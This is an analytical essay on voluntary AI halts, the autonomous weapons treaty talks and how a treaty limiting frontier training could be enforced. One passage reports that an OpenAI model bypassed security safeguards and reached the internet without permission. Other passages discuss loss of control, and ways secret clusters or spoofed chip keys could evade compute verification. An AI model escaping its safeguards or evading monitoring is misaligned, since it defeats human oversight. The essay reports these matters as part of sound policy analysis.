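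| Anthropic, pretraining | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Enough progress on safety and security, in Anthropic's judgment |
| Anthropic, releases | General release of new frontier models | No date given | Better misuse classifiers, in Anthropic's judgment |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier-advancing model in capabilities research | 14 days per model | The end of the 14 days |

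Only Microsoft tied its halt to something it can't bring about alone, the passage of a federal law. It would still have to judge whether a law was good enough, but until one passes, it can't sell to the police without openly breaking its word, even if a competitor starts to or a new executive likes the idea. Congress has passed no such law in six years, which is why the halt has lasted so long.

Anthropic sets its own standard and judges whether it has met it. This is less of a problem for a six-week delay than for a long one, since a company that wanted to resume early could have announced a shorter delay. It matters more in January, when Anthropic must decide whether it has made enough progress while its competitors are training their next models.

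Axon, which makes most American police body cameras, is an example of how a halt without firm terms can end. In 2019 it decided, on the advice of its ethics board, not to put face matching in its cameras for the time being. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watchlist. This didn't break a promise, because Axon had never committed to wait for a law or for any particular evidence.

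### What outsiders can check

A police contract usually leaves a public record, which is how journalists found IBM's British contract and the FBI's interest in Rekognition. These records rarely show which features an agency used, but a company that sold face searches to a big-city police force would have trouble hiding the sale for long.

Training runs are much harder to see from outside. In June 2026 Anthropic itself argued that a coordinated pause would need a credible way for laboratories to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The public has little evidence of Anthropic's own delay beyond the company's word. The best independent witnesses are the evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture who now work inside Anthropic, because they have access like an employee's and could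 probably tell whether a large run had begun.

They would find it harder to establish what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case the dates in the announcement could all be accurate without the delay setting the company back. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant deception. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so investors could also sue it over a false account of its plans. These are decent reasons to believe that the delay is real, but they don't show how much work the company would have done in those six weeks.

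The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because it restricts what staff ask a model to do. Outsiders would need to see records of how researchers used the model, and someone would have to decide which requests counted as capabilities research. For example, a programmer who uses the new model to fix a data-processing tool may unintentionally be helping to build the next model.

### Cost and competition

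The 2020 halts cost the companies little. Amazon's best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid about $7 a month for its searches, and Microsoft had no police departments as customers. Amazon's moratorium did change what at least one department could do, because the sheriff's office stopped using Rekognition when the moratorium began.

For the same reason, other vendors had little business to take over. Most American police forces that used facial recognition already bought it from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, and none of those companies stopped. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, publicly contrasted his company with those leaving the market. In 2023 he told the BBC that Clearview had run nearly a million searches for US police. The halts didn't leave the police short of suppliers, though nobody has shown that they sent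 customers to Clearview.

Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed unworried. Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after a stock market launch that raised $81 billion. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, since Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating that weekend. Customers may care more. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some startups that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI became alarmed after the two companies promised in September to slow down.

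The staff transfers could set the company back more than the postponed run. The company can start that run in January, but people who have moved to safety work indefinitely won't be available to help with it. This would fit Lifland's estimate that postponing the run by itself gains only two or three days.

Rojas reports that Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google have kept up frequent model updates, but OpenAI has also lost time. Heath reported its pause in August. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. This may be part of the same episode. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks OpenAI has lost about as much time to safety problems as Anthropic has given up. If so, Anthropic's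 position relative to its main rival has hardly changed.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Landymore sarcastically implied that Altman was himself in a position to do something about the pace.

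### Should one company stop alone?

When one vendor stops selling facial recognition, residents benefit wherever the police department goes without it, even if the next town buys from someone else. The benefit is less certain when one developer stops frontier training. If the fear is that some company will lose control of a very capable model, stopping helps only if it makes that outcome less likely or delays it.

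Critics of the delay mostly think Anthropic should have stopped altogether. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Häggström, who thinks the company is on course to cause a catastrophe, had earlier compared its plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He calculates that if we would lose control after six more generations of Claude, a 14-day wait after each would delay that by 84 days. Amodei thinks a longer wait would be wise but has not adopted one without a requirement that competitors do the same. Häggström disagrees, arguing that anyone on track to destroy the world must take any chance to delay it, whatever others do.

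This is one side of a debate over SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have criticised the essay *Against SURA*.

Dearnaley gives a numerical case against stopping alone. If AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well when a careful company builds it quickly, but only 60% when someone else does, a careful company that drops out makes things worse. But stopping might also persuade the others to stop. If a general halt would raise the chance to, say, 95%, stopping alone is the better choice when it has more than about a 57% chance of causing that halt. The dispute is therefore partly about how likely other companies are to follow one that stops.

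Amodei believes that companies can influence each other by example, but on smaller steps. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. That kind of influence might spread a 14-day wait, which is easy to copy, but it seems much less likely to spread a six-month one.

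### Do voluntary halts lead to law or replace it?

On one view, a voluntary halt makes legislation more likely, because a company that has already stopped has less to lose from a legal limit and a new reason to want one that binds its rivals. Sceptics expect a halt to make legislation less likely, because the problem looks solved and legislators move on. Karpf comes close to this position, arguing that no one can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

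Congress did turn to other issues after June 2020. That month Democrats introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition, and they reintroduced it in later years, but it never passed. When Amazon extended its halt in 2021, it removed the one deadline that might have forced a decision. But Congress also failed to pass a general privacy law in those years, and no company had halted anything in that area, so it might well have done nothing about facial recognition even without the halts. The halts didn't stop cities from acting. Boston passed its ban two weeks after the announcements, and Portland passed its two ordinances in September.

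Companies that asked for regulation didn't necessarily want the same rules as their critics. Microsoft had backed a Washington state law, passed in March 2020, that let public agencies use facial recognition under certain conditions, and the ACLU opposed it as too weak. Amazon lobbied Portland while the city was considering its ban.

The record from 2026 is short, but one voluntary step did spread. After Anthropic agreed in September to let in outside evaluators, Altman promised the same within hours, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). Amodei notes that a later White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Trump did not support slowing down, and called its premise a "sick conspiracy" two days after Amodei's first essay. Outside evaluation, which leaves companies free to continue at full speed, therefore gained more support than slowing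 down.

Amodei presents Anthropic's new measures as first steps towards the law he wants, and the 14-day wait could serve as one. Lifland welcomes it partly as practice. If Anthropic published what its researchers couldn't do during the wait and which cases were hard to classify, legislators could write a better rule for a 60- or 90-day wait. They would learn less from the pretraining delay, which could end before the new Congress holds a hearing on it.

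Laws also restrict activities that companies never promised to stop. In December 2025 Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, began offering facial recognition to American households. Amazon's moratorium allowed this because it applies only to the police. But Ring did not offer the feature in Illinois and Texas, which have biometric privacy laws, or in Portland.

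## The campaign to ban autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began pressing for a treaty against autonomous weapons in 2013, ten years before the pause letter. There is still no treaty, although AI ethics and AI safety advocates both support one, as do most governments, the UN Secretary-General and the Pope.

### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without human intervention. This definition comes from *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. A person still launches the weapon and decides roughly where and for how long it will operate. Its software then compares sensor data with a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank, and the weapon attacks if the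 match is close enough. The person who launched it may not know who or what it will hit, or when.

An armed drone is not autonomous in this sense if a pilot watches the video and chooses each target. Software that recommends targets to an officer, who approves the strike, is not autonomous either. Some weapons that navies have used for decades are autonomous, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could react, but hardly anyone wants to ban them.

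Most supporters of a treaty therefore want a two-part rule. The first part would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and those that target people directly. The second would limit the types of target, area, duration and scale of use for the rest. The ICRC says the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons". Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that has led the campaign since 2013, first asked for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons but now supports the two-part rule.

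It isn't clear how widely armies use such weapons. The ICRC calls them "already a reality", but in August neither it nor the UN had confirmed their use on the battlefield, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). Wreckage rarely shows whether a person or a program chose the target. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya and could attack without a data link, but it didn't establish that they had attacked without one.

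### Why both groups want a treaty

AI ethics advocates object first to dehumanisation, because the weapon treats a person as a pattern of sensor data and nobody considers whether that particular person should die. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, called this a moral red line in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) and said it was "not something that you can fix with better technology".

Campaigners also worry about accountability, since a court can punish a commander but not a machine. They worry about bias too, because software that has to tell fighters from civilians might rely on age, sex, clothing or whether someone carries a rifle, and carrying a rifle means different things in different places. Error rates in facial recognition can vary a hundredfold between groups, and a false match by a weapon could kill someone.

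AI safety advocates worry more about how many of these weapons could be used and how fast they act. Because the weapons need no pilots, one person could launch thousands of them. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that, unlike nuclear weapons, some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or build, so criminals and armed groups will get them. Rival systems might also react to each other faster than commanders can intervene. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compared this in *Army of None* (2018) to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs drove prices down within minutes.

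Ethics advocates worry about a lack of accountability and safety advocates about a loss of control, but these are largely the same problem, which is that nobody decided on a particular attack. Each group could also support the treaty without accepting the other's view of the future. But the two groups would react differently to better technology. More accurate sensors would weaken the complaint about bias but make mass use more likely, because armies buy more of the weapons that work well.

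### The military and legal case against a ban

Opponents of a ban argue that the law already covers these weapons. International humanitarian law, the rules on how to fight a war, requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions before attacking. A weapon that can't be used within those rules is already illegal, whether or not it is autonomous. The US prefers to let each country impose its own controls in line with that law, and the UK has argued that the existing rules are enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

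American policy controls autonomous weapons without forbidding them. A Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review most new systems. A defence secretary can rewrite the directive.

If existing law were enough, these governments would lose very little by accepting a protocol that only restated it, so their resistance suggests that they expect a protocol to restrict them. They could reply that a new treaty would introduce vague terms, such as "meaningful human control", that courts and rivals would then argue over.

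The military argument against a ban is stronger. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and in Ukraine both sides have responded with drones that can finish an attack on their own. An army that gave these up would lose drones whenever the enemy jammed them. The two-part rule would still allow such drones against tanks and artillery, under restrictions. But small drones in Ukraine mostly attack soldiers, and the first part would prohibit using autonomous drones for that. An army short of troops might consider it unreasonable to give up that use while its enemy keeps it.

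Some opponents of a ban also expect autonomous weapons to save lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine feels no fear or desire for revenge, and that it can hold its fire because it doesn't need to protect itself. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman add that a ban might prevent such gains, and that it would be hard to define which weapons it covers because automation increases gradually. The ICRC answers that the most technologically advanced wars of recent years have brought widespread devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. That is a good reason for scepticism, but it doesn't test Arkin's claim, because humans approved most of the strikes in those wars.

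### From 2013 to the review conference

The campaign began in April 2013. That month, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked every country to adopt a moratorium on testing, producing and using lethal autonomous robots until governments agreed on an international framework. No major military power adopted the moratorium.

Governments took up autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its five protocols each deal with a type of weapon or its remains, as Løvold explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Governments held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

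The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in July 2015, a year after the talks began. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with Stephen Hawking and Musk. They predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for any army and suitable for assassinations or for killing one ethnic group. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, this one caused no major dispute with AI ethics advocates, who were asking for much the same thing. By 2021, UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, was listing the AI experts alongside Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and 26 Nobel laureates as supporters of new law.

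The CCW's review conference that year ended without agreement to negotiate, and Human Rights Watch blamed the major military powers in a December 2021 statement. Supporters then went to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2023. In the committee votes, 161 states supported the resolution in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots, 156 in 2025, and 163 on 29 October 2026, as Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for one without wanting a treaty.

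Fewer states wanted to begin negotiating, but their number grew faster. Just over 40 CCW parties supported a joint statement in September 2025. A year later, 76 states wanted negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

The expert group finished its report that same week, in early September 2026. All its members accepted a description of lethal autonomous weapons and agreed that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts. Human Rights Watch found that the final version no longer mentioned ethics, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable. References to design and development were also removed. Those cuts would leave a future treaty closer to a ban on use alone, which would let countries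 keep developing weapons they had promised not to use.

### How the consensus rule worked

The CCW has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision, even on minor matters. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes because they had agreed to skip the general debate.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with two proposals to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft within a year, while Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed finishing by 2028. The United States instead wanted five years to discuss optional guidelines. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day.

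By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Under majority voting they would probably have won easily.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened instead. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but he gives enough detail to follow the text from one day to the next:

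- By Thursday evening, the important parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that someone disputes. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, delegates discussed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- Overnight, the majority offered a protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts.
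- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still refused.
- By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The conference adopted that last version on 21 November. The parties have until 2028 to write an instrument, which could be a binding protocol or voluntary guidelines, and any of them can veto it again at the end.

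The majority kept conceding because the expert group's mandate was about to expire. If the conference had failed, supporters of a treaty would have lost their only official negotiations, whereas Russia would have lost nothing it wanted. The consensus rule therefore let Russia demand concessions in exchange for its agreement.

Accounts differ on how much of the blame belongs to the United States. Løvold thinks the United States and Russia both got what they wanted. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. It also lists the UK, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that resisted a binding law. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier report that France and Germany had joined a call for a strict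 negotiating mandate in October. Perhaps they were willing to negotiate a treaty but not to sign whatever emerged, in which case the figure of 98 overstates how many countries would join.

Not everyone considered the result a failure. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that it could be seen as either positive or negative (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

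The older mandates give the Swiss view some support. In 2021 the parties told the experts to work out "possible measures" (UN, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). Now they want the instrument itself. The mandate has advanced one step every two or three years, and at that pace the technology will be well ahead of the parties.

### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

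In 1995 the parties to the CCW agreed on a protocol banning blinding laser weapons, which the ICRC cites as proof that governments can act before a weapon becomes widespread. Human Rights Watch prefers as models the later treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, which governments negotiated outside the CCW. In a December 2021 commentary, it recommended either a stand-alone process or one that the UN General Assembly sets up.

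| Treaty | Where governments made it | What it prohibits | Major powers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | In the CCW, by consensus | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | None |
| Anti-personnel landmines, 1997 | Outside the CCW, in talks Canada began | Using, developing, making, stockpiling or transferring them | United States, Russia, China, India |
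| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Outside the CCW, in talks Norway began | Using, developing, making, stockpiling or transferring them | United States, Russia, China, India |

States accepted the laser protocol partly because it required little of them. Few armies had blinding lasers or relied on them in their war plans, and the protocol doesn't cover lasers that measure distance or guide bombs, even if they sometimes damage eyes. Armies would find autonomous weapons much harder to give up because they already want them for many different jobs.

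Supporters of a cluster munitions treaty started in the same position as supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty are in now. In 2006 six governments, including Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, asked the CCW to negotiate a binding agreement (UN, *Proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally-binding instrument*, 2006). Those four were also among the seven in 2026. When the CCW refused, Norway invited willing countries to Oslo, and they had a treaty in about 15 months.

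The landmine and cluster munitions treaties, made outside the CCW, are stricter, but the heaviest users of these weapons never joined. Even so, parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared. Some countries that didn't join also changed their behaviour. The United States stopped exporting landmines in 1992 and used almost none for decades.

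That restraint weakened when countries felt threatened. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending landmines the following year. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. Countries far from any likely war have mostly stayed in the treaties.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software.

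### The call to halt AI in the kill chain

The CCW talks are about weapons that choose their own targets. Much of the AI that armies use in war only recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person, so the two-part rule wouldn't cover it. In June 2026 the digital rights group Access Now, Amnesty International and more than 200 other organisations and individuals demanded in a joint statement that armies stop using AI to recommend targets as well.

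Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on governments to stop using AI, including large language models, in military targeting, and to stop selling such systems to others. It sets no condition for ending the halt on targeting, so the halt is effectively a ban. For AI that supports other military decisions, the signatories want a moratorium on exports until accountability and meaningful human control are possible. They also want companies to refuse contracts with armies that may be violating international law.

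Campaigners don't believe that keeping a "human in the loop" solves the problem, because a person who approves recommendations fast enough is no longer really checking them. American and Israeli forces reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 48 hours of the war, or about 40 an hour. According to press investigations cited by the Guardian, the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 100 officers shared the reviews, each would have six minutes per decision.

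This doesn't prove that AI caused more civilian deaths. The signatories acknowledge that much about the software's role in Iran is unclear, and planners can prepare a long list of targets before a war begins. Without AI, an army might also strike as many targets with less information about each. The signatories demand, among other things, that governments disclose how they use AI in war, which would help settle the question.

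Their objection also applies to the two-part rule. If human approval can become a formality, a treaty that requires human control might legitimize the practice they oppose unless it also specifies how much time and information the person must have.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

The joint statement names Anthropic's Claude, among other systems. The signatories cite an NBC investigation that found Claude was supporting attacks on Iran. They also quote Anthropic in support of their position, because the company had just had a serious dispute with the US defence department about autonomous weapons.

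Anthropic's military contract excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Defence Department demanded that AI companies allow "any lawful use" of their models. It said it had no plans for either excluded use, but that a supplier could not dictate what the military did within the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally aimed at firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

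Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to the purpose of mass domestic surveillance, which he thought was incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power" them. He added that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and offered to help make them more reliable. So on weapons he was asking for something like a moratorium, whereas Hinds's moral objection would justify a ban.

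The exclusion was also narrow, leaving the military free to use Claude to analyse intelligence and suggest targets as long as a person made the final decision. The war with Iran began two days after Amodei's statement. Anthropic's position was stricter than the government would accept, but it allowed most of what the June signatories wanted to stop.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It said it had the same two limits, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard. The contract language it published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Department policy permits some autonomous weapons, so the restriction may not exclude much.

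Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they looked like retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while that case continued.

The dispute shows that a company's own limits can do little when the customer is a government. A developer can refuse a sale, at considerable cost, but the army can buy from a competitor the same evening. Employees have also tried to influence their companies. In April more than 560 people at Google asked its chief executive to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. Google had promised not to build AI for weapons but dropped that promise in 2025.

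### What shared support has achieved

Agreement between the two groups has helped to build a very large coalition. Government support for negotiations more than doubled in little over a year. The agreement may have contributed to this, but the heavy use of drones in wars probably did more. Most governments now accept the two-part rule and some requirement of human control, ideas few were discussing in 2013, but no country has had to give up a weapon as a result.

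The campaign to ban autonomous weapons was united from early on, but it still couldn't overcome opposition from the governments that were building them. Advocates who quarrelled over the 2023 pause letter therefore might not get much further by no longer criticising each other. A government that gives up a weapon has to worry about its enemies, and one that stops frontier training would have the same fear, whereas a city council can ban its own police from using facial recognition without worrying about what the next town does.

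The campaign failed partly because of where it took place. The 98 states could negotiate their own treaty, and Løvold thinks they will now have to. China has shown some willingness to accept a new protocol, according to the Guardian, but Russia would almost certainly stay out, and the United States probably would too. A treaty without such countries was still worthwhile for landmines, because each country that joined had fewer mines to clear and fewer injured civilians. A treaty on frontier training would gain much less from the membership of countries that have no frontier developers.

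Three days after the Geneva conference, ICRC president Spoljaric (2026) made the case for human control to the UN Security Council in *No weapon, technology or method of war should put the conduct*. Russia and the United States also have vetoes there.

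## How a limit on frontier training would be enforced

No government has enforced a limit on frontier training, so the evidence about how to do it comes from designs and models, not tests. According to Fortune, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* think even the tools to enforce a limit are missing.

The most complete design is MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out and explain each article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they describe many of the numbers as guesses. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body would organise inspections and propose changes to the limits. Either country could veto the body's decisions and so block almost anything, though two governments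 can still decide faster than the 128 that have to agree on rules for autonomous weapons.

### The limits on training

Scher and colleagues would limit the computation used to train a model, because its abilities are hard to predict. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs, and set three thresholds.

| Computation | New model | Further training of an existing model |
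|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it | Inspectors must approve it |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. Companies could keep running those models and selling access to them. The technical body could also allow larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medicine.

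To check a run, inspectors multiply the number of chips by their speed and by the time. The treaty measures speed in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. During training, an H100 can realistically perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, half its maximum at the low numerical precision that Scher and colleagues assume. Suppose a company wants to train a new model on 1,000 H100s for 10 days, or 864,000 seconds:

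1,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 864,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The company could legally do the 10-day run once it had approval. Two more days would take the run just over 10²⁴ FLOP, which the treaty prohibits. Even the 10-day run would be illegal if the company used it to improve a model it already had.

To get approval, the company would have to show its training code and data to the technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run began. The inspectors would check that the company used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could halt the run later if the model showed worrying abilities.

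### Finding the chips

Inspectors can use this arithmetic only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

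Each government would give the technical body a register of its clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. The government would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

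Scher and colleagues set the registration threshold at 16 H100s because an unregistered owner with that many could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A threshold this low is difficult to enforce. Data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence agencies can probably find those with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. The first register would therefore almost certainly be incomplete.

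New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China's growing domestic chip industry complicates this, but the treaty would cover it.

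### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to tell training apart from inference (running a finished model for users). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several ways to do this. In compute accounting, a data centre logs every job. Inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust, then check whether the unexplained chip time is enough for an illegal run.

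Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. A data centre could therefore have fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow links between the groups. It could still answer users' questions, but it would struggle to combine all its chips for a large training run.

More sophisticated methods would build the monitoring into the chip. A chip's response times to servers around the world could reveal its approximate location, though someone who extracted its secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. They think inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology by counting chips and installing cameras. Under the draft treaty, owners would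 have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

The draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections of suspected secret sites per country each year, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. Both countries would have to rely on their own spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft promises protection and asylum.

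### Why a fixed cap leaks

AI would still improve even if every country obeyed the thresholds. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains that a cap on computation, even one below what companies commonly use, would not pause progress, because better algorithms and data would keep making models more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year.

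At that rate, after one year a developer would need only 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP to match the best new model the treaty allowed at the start. After a little over four years, 10²² FLOP would be enough. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train such a model in about a week without telling an inspector, and a developer who used the full 10²⁴ FLOP could build a much stronger one. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

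Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong. They want to restrict the research instead, although they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

### Restricting research

The draft covers research into better ways to train general-purpose models, training methods that work across many scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Research for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. A division of the technical body would decide which covered research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision.

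*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance. AI companies would face the closest supervision. Software could screen their code for forbidden experiments, and the companies might have to register research plans in advance and accept resident auditors. To find secret projects, governments would rely more on intelligence agencies, interviews, searches, sting operations and whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

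A limit would be hardest to enforce on small experiments. About half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, and Scher considers experiments of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so a secret team would eventually want a big cluster to test them. If inspectors reviewed every large run for unfamiliar methods, the team could not run those tests in a declared data centre.

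Scher thinks tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, which is few enough for governments to track. Most would probably obey a law against the research, and investors would leave. Scher guesses informally that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

That guess is less reassuring if AI systems do the research. A secret project would then need fewer human experts who might reveal it, and could depend mainly on chips. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem. When Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty in 2025, they didn't think existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, Amodei cited AI's contribution to AI research as a reason to slow down. Inspectors would now have to consider what existing models are doing as well as who is training new ones.

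### Penalties

Each country would punish its own researchers and companies for violations. Scher and colleagues don't specify the sentences but want them severe enough to deter people. A government that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and then take the matter to the Executive Council. The council could order closer monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions.

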